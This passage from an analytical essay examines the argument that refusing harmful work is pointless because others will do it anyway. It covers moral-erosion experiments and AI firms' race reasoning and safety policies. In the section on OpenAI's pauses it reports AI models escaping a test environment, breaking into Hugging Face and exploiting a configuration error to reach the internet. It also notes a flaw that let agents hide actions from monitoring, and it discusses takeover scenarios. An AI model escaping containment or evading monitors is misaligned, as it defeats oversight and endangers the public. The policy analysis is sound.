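Comparing one round without bargaining to ten rounds with bargaining almost exactly reproduces the gap that Falk and Szech found. But when the number of rounds is the same, bargaining makes no significant difference. Part of the effect of repetition comes from counting each person's most selfish round, but students' median prices were also lower over ten rounds. Bartling and colleagues suggest that some students may have treated a generous choice in one round as permission for a selfish one in another.

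### When one refusal cannot stop the harm

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, came closer to the replacement argument. They put 128 people into groups of eight, each group with eight mice. Each person could take €10 for themselves, but if anyone in a group did, all eight of its mice died. In these groups 58.6 per cent took the money, including at least one person in every group, so all the groups' mice died. Of the 124 people who each decided alone about one mouse, 46.0 per cent took the money.

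The mice were surplus laboratory animals, which laboratories commonly gas, so they would have died anyway. Participants learned this only after the experiment and therefore could not have used it as an excuse.

Falk and colleagues explain the difference with a calculation. Suppose a woman deciding alone would let eight mice die for no less than €40. In a group, refusing saves the mice only if the other seven also refuse. If she puts the chance of that at 25 per cent, refusing is worth 0.25 × €40 = €10 to her, the same amount she gives up by refusing. If she thinks the chance is lower, she takes the money. Her decision makes refusing less worthwhile for the others, so people with stronger scruples may give in too. Participants who thought they were less likely to be decisive did take the money more often. But about 18 per cent of those who were sure they could not save the mice still refused,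 so some people seem to consider more than results.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 481 people, mostly students, who could take €10 or let a charity for children with cancer have €15. Of those deciding alone, 39.7 per cent took the money. In groups of eight, where one person taking the money cancelled the whole group's donation of €120, 58.3 per cent did. The participants then unexpectedly had to choose again, after those in groups had learned that refusing had achieved nothing. The share taking the money rose to 70.8 per cent in the groups but hardly changed among those deciding alone.

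In another version, the members of a group chose one after another and could see what the others had done. Overall, 72.1 per cent took the money, including about 95 per cent of those who knew that someone had already destroyed the donation. Only 43.3 per cent of those who went first took it, hardly more than among people deciding alone. Those who went first may have hoped to set an example or feared being blamed for starting, but by the second round 76.7 per cent of them took the money.

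These groups resemble the two pesticide firms more than the shopkeeper, because every member can take the money and no competitor gains the €10 that someone refuses. The results show that people behave more selfishly when their refusal is unlikely to prevent the harm, but they do not show how people react to seeing a rival take the profit.

People can behave this way even when a calculation of results gives them no reason to. *How Noise Shapes Social Choice* (Höchtl, Kerschbamer and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which people decided how much to give someone else, but a fixed outcome sometimes replaced their decision. When replacement was likely enough, generous people gave less, even if the fixed outcome was selfish. The odds should not change an ordinary calculation, because the gift and its cost are real only if the person's own choice counts. People may feel less responsible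 for a choice that will probably not count.

### Does a clear norm weaken the excuse?

*The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2017) tested the replacement argument more directly. Some participants knew that if they didn't take a selfish action, someone else could, while others could not be replaced. Those who could be replaced were more inclined to act selfishly, but only when no social norm classified the action as immoral.

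If this is right, the argument is most persuasive where people have not yet agreed that something is wrong, as with many new technologies. But the evidence may be weaker than it first seemed. In 2017 the researchers described a "clear pattern", but in the published version Bartling and Özdemir (2023) say only that their data are "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm limits the excuse. A norm could also reduce selfish behaviour in general, whether or not a replacement is available. To show that a norm weakens the excuse, a study would have to compare how much the presence of a replacement changes behaviour with and without the norm.

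In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024) found that replacement reasoning can override even a norm. In their markets of five buyers and five sellers, each trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 to UNICEF for measles vaccines. The first trades gave a buyer and a seller up to €3.80 to share, but the last gave them only €0.20. All traders faced the same costs and values, so any trader could take another's place without losing money.

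In one version of the experiment, each person could trade only once, so a seller who stayed out reduced the maximum number of trades from five to four. In another, everyone could trade three times, and staying out also reduced the total. Traders in both versions behaved more selfishly than people deciding alone, but still passed up some profits. In an unrestricted version, any trader could make all 15 trades, so staying out prevented none. The amount of trading there was statistically indistinguishable from the amount expected of purely selfish people. About 83 per cent of traders in this version tried to make trades with tiny gains, compared with 16 per cent in the one-trade version and 32 per cent in the three-trade version.

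### Changing minds or losing the business

A market's total sales do not show whether its traders have changed their minds. Suppose four buyers and four sellers refuse on principle, and the remaining buyer and seller make all 15 trades. UNICEF loses as much as if all ten had traded, but nobody has become less moral. This is market selection, in which the least scrupulous traders determine how much harm the market does. Air travel may work partly like this. Ziegler and colleagues cite an estimate that 12 per cent of American adults take 68 per cent of all flights, which means that restraint by many people has little effect on the total.

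Norm erosion, by contrast, means that people come to regard the act as more acceptable. Participants judged trading in a market a little less harshly than a similar choice made alone. But although they traded far more in the unrestricted market, they thought trading about equally inappropriate in all three, so they were breaking a norm they still recognised. Andrew Fastow, the Enron finance chief who went to prison for helping to conceal the company's losses, later expressed the same thought in a remark that Falk and colleagues quote: "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it."

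Market selection cannot explain why 83 per cent of people tried to make the least profitable trades. Ziegler and colleagues tested this with an unrestricted market containing only people whose earlier choices put them near the middle of the moral range, and told them so. Selection should have had much less effect with few unscrupulous traders to take over, but people traded just as much.

The researchers also changed what traders believed about each other. They told some that an average of 8.5 people had tried to make the thirteenth trade in an earlier session, and others that nobody had. Those who heard about more activity were more active themselves. This supports the replacement explanation, because hearing that everybody else is trading makes a trader feel replaceable. But hearing this may also lead her to trade because it makes trading seem normal.

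In a 2022 version of the paper, Ziegler and colleagues also report that people came out of the markets too pessimistic about other people's morals. A trader who trades only because she thinks she is replaceable looks just like one who doesn't care about the vaccines. Others may then expect her to trade whatever they do, which gives them a reason to trade too. In an assurance game, this mistake could keep firms in a trade that most of them would rather see end.

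The distinction matters for policy because removing the worst trader helps if the problem is selection, but not if everybody else is ready to take over. A limit on the whole market would address both problems, and traders who already think the trade is wrong may welcome it.

Ziegler and colleagues' result is hard to reconcile with Bartling and Özdemir's, since 841 of 1,022 participants rated even a simple choice to take €1 instead of giving €1.50 to UNICEF as inappropriate. This norm may have been weaker because each trade did so little harm. Traders also saw the market continue without them over four periods, and the second round in Bonn suggests that people may follow a norm until they see that following it has achieved nothing. No experiment has yet varied both the strength of the norm and the amount of experience, so these explanations remain guesses.

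### Flights, T-shirts and apples

In *Excuse My Behavior*, Danzer and Holzmann (2025) tried to explain the disagreement with a preregistered survey experiment on 2,369 German adults. Each participant made three imaginary shopping decisions between a cheap, polluting product and a more expensive, cleaner one. In one, a flight from Munich to Paris cost €85 and a train €110. The researchers picked a fifth of the participants at random and made one of their choices real. Someone who had chosen the flight received the €25 difference in cash, while choosing the train led to a donation that would cut carbon dioxide emissions by 156 kilograms.

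Some participants also read that the flight would take place anyway and that someone else might take it if they did not. This made them 5.5 percentage points more likely to choose the flight than people who received no extra information. A similar statement made people 5.4 points more likely to choose an ordinary cotton T-shirt over an organic one, though the evidence for this is weak. It had no significant effect on whether people bought apples from New Zealand instead of Germany.

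Other participants read that if they did not take the flight, a seat might remain empty. This "waste excuse" was about twice as effective, raising the choice of the flight by 12.1 points, the T-shirt by 11.5 and the apples by 7.9. The two excuses rest on opposite predictions about whether somebody else will take the seat. Merely telling people that the flight would definitely go and that others faced the same decision had no significant effect.

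Neither excuse was true of the real consequences, because a participant who gave up the €25 triggered the donation whatever anyone else did. Participants may not have thought this through, or may have answered as if they were really booking a trip, but the result suggests that the argument can influence people even when their own choice makes a difference.

Participants who read the replacement statement also believed that more people would choose the flight, but did not rate flying as significantly more acceptable. They rated the New Zealand apples as more acceptable but were no more likely to buy them. So the statement did not seem to work mainly by changing what people thought society approved of. These results are preliminary, and Danzer and Holzmann had not yet analysed how changes in norms related to individual choices.

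### From students to boards

The Bonn and Zurich experiments used mostly students, and the sums were usually €10 or less. Danzer and Holzmann's survey found that the excuse can also affect adults in general, but the effect was small and uneven. These studies are good evidence that many ordinary people will do something they dislike if they think refusing is useless. We cannot infer from them how much more napalm or coal a company will sell because its directors believe this.

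Company directors might behave better or worse than the students in Bonn. The students chose anonymously and collected their money in sealed envelopes, whereas directors may have to explain themselves to employees, journalists or a court. But directors also have another excuse, because they can say that they owe profits to shareholders. They also face similar decisions year after year, and group behaviour in Bonn became more selfish with experience.

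The participants knew the rules that made them replaceable, while a company has to estimate how quickly its rivals could take over, and may prefer to believe they would do so quickly. Falk and colleagues found little sign of such bias in Bonn. People with nothing at stake gave much the same estimates of their chances of being decisive as those who could take the €10, and both groups greatly overestimated those chances. But €10 is a weak motive for self-deception compared with a company's main source of income.

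Companies also have options that the experiments ruled out. A student in Bonn could not agree with the other seven members of her group that they would all refuse, and a trader in the UNICEF market could not ask for a limit on trades. The experiments therefore measure what people do when they cannot change the rules, but a large company often can change them.

Selection may also be stronger in real industries, because executives choose where to work, whereas Ziegler and colleagues assigned people to markets. In an experiment by Florian Schneider and colleagues, morally questionable tasks came to pay more, and people sorted themselves between those tasks and others. If the same happens in hazardous industries, some of the people most likely to refuse will have left, or never joined, before the board meets.

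## How have AI companies used the argument, and what did rivals do when one held back?

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If AI was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied, "Probably worth a conversation", according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*. About six months later they and several others founded OpenAI.

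Altman starts with an inevitability claim and moves straight to the better-us argument. He could not use the plain replacement argument, because Y Combinator was not yet building anything that Google could have built in its place. Only a company already in a market can argue that rivals would replace it if it left, so a newcomer has to show that joining will make things better.

Altman tried to do this a month later. In an email reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, he proposed creating the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", because he thought the safest future was one in which many people had the technology. Musk's version was a race argument. He was more worried about who would win, and feared that DeepMind, Google's AI company, would produce one mind to rule the world. In 2017, when Musk wanted control of OpenAI, its chief scientist,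 Ilya Sutskever, wrote that if they were all afraid of a dictatorship under DeepMind's founder, they should not set up a structure in which Musk could become a dictator instead.

Others later made the better-us argument about OpenAI. A group of its researchers left and founded Anthropic in 2021. In its constitution for its model Claude, Anthropic describes its position as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. Musk founded xAI in 2023. Each founder may have been sincere, but anyone who distrusts the existing companies can use the argument to start another, which adds to the competition each time.

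A company that makes this argument will also find it hard to slow down if it justifies its work by its influence and thinks that influence depends on being among the leaders. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay OpenAI published in September 2026, the company's current chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recalls that in about 2017 it began to seek far more computing power than it had planned, because it believed this was the only way to be at the frontier and influence the effects of artificial general intelligence.

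Governments use the race argument more bluntly. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 8 September 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. If China pulled ahead on AI, he added, "then nothing else matters". Taken literally, this would justify any risk short of losing the race, much as Senator McMahon's warning of near-certain catastrophe did for the hydrogen bomb. Bessent was also addressing only a unilateral American pause, and China might accept a joint pause even if it refused to follow an American one.

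Katja Grace of AI Impacts had objected to this way of thinking in a 2022 essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She argued that people who worry about AI often dismiss slowing it down without examining the idea, and that they call the situation an arms race without checking the payoffs. In the extreme case, the winner loses control of the AI, so winning is worth nothing and neither side gains by racing.

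Some of the companies' researchers now say similar things. Axios quotes Pachocki as writing that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". The same week, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly and that he would not contribute to their race. Unlike Rotblat, he could give his reasons publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. But Hubinger also said that Anthropic was trying its best, and he did not say he was resigning.

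### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. The policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and implied that the company would stop training and releasing models if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful companies could no longer do the safety research they do now. This is the better-us argument, since it implies that pausing alone could make the world less safe. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, made a more modest claim in a TIME interview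 that Futurism quotes. He said the company had felt that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge because of a forecast about its rivals. The forecast may be right, but Christensen thinks a seller should have to support this kind of claim with evidence.

Anthropic (2026) also gives reasons that have little to do with being replaced. It says that its tests could no longer show that the risk of a model helping to make biological weapons was low, but could not show that it was high either, which made it difficult to persuade others to act. It also cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the strictest standard of security for AI models is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. No company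 could keep a promise to meet that standard now, whatever its competitors did. But the old policy would have required Anthropic to stop in that case, and its reason for not stopping is the argument about competitors.

Anthropic's policy included an exception for competitors from the beginning. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund trace it to a footnote in the 2023 version. The footnote covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended the exception to any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Before 2026, Anthropic started from a high standard and could lower it if competitors did not match it. It now starts from a lower standard and promises to raise it if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

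OpenAI had written a similar exception into its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. It said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly.

Anthropic's promises about competitors apply mainly to "highly capable" models, such as one that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until it is at least as careful as they are. Neither promise applies when several companies are close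 together and one of them is careless, which is when people most often say that a competitor will go ahead anyway.

The second promise is a weak conditional commitment, because Anthropic names no rivals and decides for itself whether the evidence is strong enough. Holden Karnofsky led the rewriting of the policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his own views, he acknowledges that these promises are meant to signal intentions rather than solve a coordination problem, and that it is very hard to know what safeguards competitors have. By July 2026 Anthropic had issued four more versions of the policy, and the latest still included the appendix on competitors.

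Karnofsky argues against Anthropic pausing alone. He thinks that as long as nobody can show convincingly that the risk is high, a pause would make the company look deluded and help its rivals raise money and hire. He also thinks a company that is winning has more influence when it proposes that everyone stop, much as a chess player in a strong position can credibly offer a draw. He accepts that pausing alone could be right in some future circumstances, but does not trust himself to define them well enough to promise a pause.

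Karnofsky also denies that the present situation is a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. A rival in a prisoner's dilemma would do the same, so the model fails only if those companies would rather race than have everybody stop. In that case, an offer of mutual restraint would not persuade them, and somebody with legal power would have to stop them. Anthropic's official explanation, a collective action problem, is more hopeful than Karnofsky's because it suggests that the companies would all prefer joint restraint if they could arrange it.

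On either account, Anthropic ought to be pressing hard for regulation, and Williams and Freund think it is doing less than its own reasoning implies. They also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, and point out that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger. They still came to see the new policy fairly favourably, partly because it requires regular public reports on risk, and partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause and prefer an honest statement of what a company will do to a promise it will not keep.

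Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, was less forgiving. In a comment in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he said he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. His criticism concerns trust more than strategy. Even if dropping the pledge was right, people have less reason to believe the next one, and conditional commitments between rivals depend on rivals believing each other's pledges.

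### Refusing military work

The new policy appeared while the Pentagon was pressuring Anthropic, and Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* reported the two stories together. The Pentagon already used Claude on classified networks, but Anthropic did not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded access for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth said he would label the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and Anthropic went to court.

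Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. But Trump allowed the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out, which suggests that officials did not expect to replace it immediately.

It is also unclear how closely OpenAI's deal matched what Anthropic had refused. OpenAI said that its agreement ruled out the same two uses, though critics thought the wording left more to the Pentagon's interpretation of the law. Altman later admitted that he had rushed the deal, and OpenAI added terms on surveillance. If those terms hold, the Pentagon found a new supplier but did not get everything that Anthropic had refused to provide. Anthropic's public stand may have contributed to this by leading people to judge OpenAI's contract by those two limits.

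Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI had signed an open letter asking their employers to keep to the same limits. They argued that the Pentagon was relying on each company's fear that another would give in, which could work only while the companies didn't know where the others stood. They were describing an assurance game, in which companies that know each other's intentions can hold out together.

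Google had faced a similar decision in 2018 over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees asked it to withdraw, in a letter rejecting the argument that Microsoft and Amazon were doing military work too. Google let the contract expire the following year and promised not to build AI for weapons. As in Dow's case, the programme continued with other contractors, including Palantir. Unlike Dow's, Google's departure was public, and employees at other companies began to protest about their own employers' military contracts. Google dropped its promise about weapons in 2025.

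### OpenAI's pauses

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its next model, Astra. In July, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a frontier AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of such concerns, and contrasted it with Anthropic's decision in February.

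OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed on 18 August how much work the company had stopped. Most of that work was reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI paused work again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet.

| What OpenAI stopped | For how long |
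|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, after the July incident |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Training of its most capable models | 11 days, ending on 1 October |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the date of the August restart and reports that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. For the second pause, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives the date training resumed, and *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* (Asianet Newsable) gives the length of the pause.

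Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any development for safety reasons, and that its own framework had committed it to pausing at the critical threshold. OpenAI was therefore acting on much the same kind of unilateral promise that Anthropic had just given up. OpenAI told reporters in August that it was rewriting the framework, so it may not make the same promise again.

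Its closest rival, Anthropic, did not join in. On 14 August, a week after the news about Astra, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios found that both companies were slowing the release of some models but that "neither is stopping". The business news site PYMNTS ran the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

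Anthropic said that it could continue because its own safeguards were good enough, not that it had to continue because of its competitors. This argument denies the danger, as Doan did when he defended napalm. The episode resembles what Anthropic had predicted in February, since one developer paused while others carried on. But if Anthropic was right about its safeguards, its decision to continue was not an example of a careless rival taking advantage.

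The August pause was also a poor test of whether rivals would follow. OpenAI announced the two weeks without reinforcement learning only after they had ended, so other companies could not respond during them. Rivals did know for ten days that the largest run was on hold, but that gave them very little time to change their plans. The pauses were also too short to show whether a rival would overtake a company that stopped for six months.

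The replacement argument is weaker when the danger is an accident during training. If a model that OpenAI is training might break out of the company's computers, stopping the training prevents that harm, and no competitor will cause it instead. A rival that keeps training might have an accident of its own, but that risk already existed. The replacement rate for such accidents is therefore close to zero unless the pause leads others to take more risks. The argument is more plausible for harms that come from releasing a model to the public, because customers who cannot get it from one company may buy something similar from another.

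Pausing was expensive for OpenAI, which wrote that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that monitoring its models added about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run them. But Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of the company's researchers would have left without a pause, after several senior safety staff had already gone. Because AI companies compete for a small number of experts, restraint may help a company attract staff, though it may also drive away customers.

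OpenAI also decided for itself when to start again. In October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported that earlier in the year they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times they had not verified the fixes. A rival deciding whether to match OpenAI's restraint would want better evidence than OpenAI's own statements.

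### Asking everyone to slow down

Axios reported that by August all the frontier AI companies had settled on the word "pacing" and signed a joint letter, Pacing the Frontier. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, took pacing to mean that companies give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to, and not that they accept a fixed delay. A commitment to pacing is easier to sign than a promise to stop, partly because each company can decide how much time is enough. Even a company that, in Karnofsky's terms, sees a rival's pause as an opportunity could sign it.

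Pachocki went further in his September essay, writing that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". Mink reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist asks for an AI slowdown* that Pachocki wants voluntary safety commitments to become mandatory standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. But Pachocki does not say what would trigger a pause, how long it would last or how the companies would agree on enforcement. Without those details, nobody could tell whether a company had broken an agreement to pause.

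Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators. If they believe this, they should welcome rules that bind all of them. Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, doubts that the industry welcomes such rules. He said that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Axios also reports that OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, including a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Such a policy would be useful, but unlike the audits Bores had in mind, it would not bind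 OpenAI's competitors.

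## Does the AI race make the argument stronger than in earlier industries?

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through a problem at length before answering. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek had mastered the same approach and released its own model, R1 (Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn't Real*, 2026). The Soviet Union took four years to match the American atomic bomb. If rivals now need only four months, an AI company seems to have better grounds than most for saying that its refusal would change nothing.

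But AI differs from earlier hazardous industries in other ways too, and some of them weaken the argument.

| | Napalm, 1965–69 | Atomic bomb, 1942–49 | Oil | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a rival to fill the gap | Probably months | Four years | Months to years, and only partly | Months |
| Capable actors | Perhaps a dozen firms | One country, then two | Dozens of producers | A handful, with others close behind |
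| Lasting advantage for the first | None | A four-year monopoly | None | Disputed |
| Harm to the builder | None | None at first | Slow, and shared with everyone | Possibly total, if it loses control |
| Effect on rivals' progress | Little | Saved the Soviets a year or two | Lower prices discourage them | Speeds them up |
| Can outsiders check that someone has stopped? | Yes | With difficulty | Yes | Partly |

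The plain replacement argument is stronger when several capable rivals could quickly replace a company that stops. The race argument depends on the winner keeping its lead, which is hard when rivals catch up quickly. If rivals can match any new model within four months, a company that stops may delay the technology by only four months, but a company that releases a model first also keeps its lead for no longer than that.

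### How close the competition is

The leading AI companies change places on public rankings about once a month, according to Arbel and Tokson. Open models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best by months. No napalm maker or oil company faced rivals who improved so quickly. But the rankings cover only models that outsiders can test, and a company may have a better one it has not released.

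Slowing AI development by even four months could reduce the risk of catastrophe. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, three companies each put half their computing power into making AI more capable. They get through the period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If all three halved that share, they would take about 22 months and the chance would fall to 66 per cent, because safety researchers would have longer to learn. The 75 per cent figure comes from a forecasting group's worked example, and Gan treats it as the upper end of a range, so the nine-point reduction is only an illustration.

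Supporters of racing can reply that a four-month lead may soon matter much more. If AI takes over AI research, each improvement could speed up the next, and whoever starts first could pull away. In Gan's scenario, the companies need about 15 months to get halfway and only three more to finish. By Gan's formula, a rival that follows the same path four months behind will have covered only about 41 per cent of the distance when the leader finishes.

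Arbel and Tokson doubt that such a lead would last. They expect diminishing returns, and think hardware and electricity will limit how fast any AI can improve itself. A rival would also enter the same cycle a few months later. But they accept that a country could win for good by using a brief lead to cripple its competitor. They think politicians who have this in mind should say so, instead of talking vaguely about winning a race.

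Close competition may also make companies less careful. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that firms which invest heavily in reducing risk may be at a disadvantage against those that put speed first. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, looked for this effect by having more than 300 people play a race game in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately, but they raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied the race.

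Players were more likely to choose the unsafe move if their opponent had just done so. Those who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead, though this result depended on the statistical method. The researchers had not planned to test either effect. They had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but found no significant difference. The experiment therefore offers only tentative support for the claim that close races make people reckless, and the risks in it fell only on the players.

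### Winning something you can't control

The race argument assumes that winning prevents the harm a rival's victory would do. Katja Grace doubts this in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026). She imagines several cities, each trying to drag a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies get one. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. The fact that the cities are racing doesn't mean that racing is in their interest. Grace thinks this matters because people use the supposed need to win to justify imposing huge risks on others and giving up on persuading their rivals to slow down.

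In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) raise a similar objection to the case for an American project to build superintelligence. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would let the first country to build it overpower every other military. But then a superintelligence that escaped control could overpower that country too. The advantage also depends on a very sudden leap in capability, because if progress were gradual, rivals could keep up or intervene in time. Such a leap would also make winning more dangerous, because it would give engineers the least time to learn how to control the system.

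Katzke and Futerman see two further dangers. A rival that expected to lose might attack the leader's data centres before the project was finished. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* similarly warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. The second danger is that, if the project succeeded, the few people in control of the superintelligence could overpower their own country's courts and legislature, undermining the democracy the project was meant to defend.

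Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the most extreme view in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If they are right, it makes no difference who wins, and both the race argument and the better-us argument fail. The plain replacement argument still holds, since everyone would die whoever built the system, but it would be very odd for a builder to rely on it. Unlike an arms dealer, whose weapons injure other people, a company that expects to die with everyone else has a selfish reason to want all its rivals to stop too.

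A good reply to Grace's image is that soldiers hidden in a neighbour's horse would mostly be the neighbour's problem, whereas a system that escaped from a rival's computers could harm everybody. A country that refuses to build superintelligence is therefore still in danger, and it may reasonably ask which choice is less dangerous. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling a superintelligence, and that if it holds back there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one. If it regards Chinese domination as no better than losing control, building carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster and holding back a 20 per cent risk, so a government that cares mainly about its own survival will build.

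This is why Katzke and Futerman hope for an agreement. They think both countries would rather stop together than race, as in the assurance game between the two pesticide firms, so neither would cheat if it trusted the other. They also argue that verification need not be perfect when the benefit of stopping together is so large. The pesticide firms each had to be at least 50 per cent confident that the other would stop. If stopping together had been worth 10 to each instead of 4, 12.5 per cent would have been enough. But a government may also think stopping alone would be a catastrophe. If it rates that outcome at −9 instead of 0, it needs to be almost 60 per cent confident, even if stopping together is worth 10.

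It is uncertain whether inspectors could provide that confidence. The largest data centres are too big to hide, but satellite images cannot show whether the chips inside are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would still stand out from most civilian AI, but they acknowledge this could change if developers learned to train such systems across many smaller sites. Their distinction is also hard to apply to companies that train their most capable models in order to sell them. Allied intelligence took about two years to establish that there was no longer a race with Germany to build an atomic bomb. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) saw little sign, as of June 2026, of an agreement to control AI arms.

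### Leaders who pull their rivals along

When Norway produces more oil, the price falls slightly and other producers have less reason to drill. An AI company that moves ahead, by contrast, tends to help its competitors advance too. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI kept its methods for o1 secret, but Arbel and Tokson think the release still helped competitors by proving that the approach worked. The first atomic bomb likewise showed the Soviet Union that such a weapon could be built.

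Rivals can also train a model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of distilling its models through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

This makes the four-month lag a poor guide to what would happen if the leader stopped. The lag measures how far behind the followers are while they have a leader to follow. Without one, they would have to find out for themselves which approaches work, and they might need much longer than four months to reach the next advance. In that case, the leader's refusal would lower the replacement rate. Nobody knows how much longer the followers would need, but it probably depends on how many companies stop. The lead changes hands often, so several companies are evidently able to make advances first, and the rest could go on learning from one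 another if only one of them withdrew.

If every company at the frontier stopped, the followers would have nobody to copy. A joint stop would be easier to arrange than in the oil industry, because so few companies can afford to train the most capable models. A similarly small number of companies made CFCs when the industry accepted a treaty. But the AI companies are in at least two rival countries, and the followers may be able to continue slowly from where the leaders stopped.

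Arbel and Tokson go further and reject the idea of an AI race between the United States and China. The space race ended when someone reached the Moon, but no comparable event would mark a win in AI. They also expect little lasting commercial advantage from being first, since customers switch easily between models. They fear that talk of a race will create one, and that it gives companies an excuse to neglect safety. They quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

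Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technological leads have lasted. For decades, rivals have failed to match the leaders in stealth aircraft or in the machines that make the most advanced chips, because these depend on huge investments and on skills that are hard to write down. AI depends on those chips, so a country that controls the supply may be able to stay ahead longer than the history of o1 suggests. Their point about leaks weakens the race argument, but it supports the plain replacement argument just as much, because if knowledge spreads so easily, a company can more plausibly say that others will soon be able to do whatever it declines to do.

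### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, showed mathematically how competition could lead teams to neglect safety even though all of them want to avoid a disaster. Their model works as follows:

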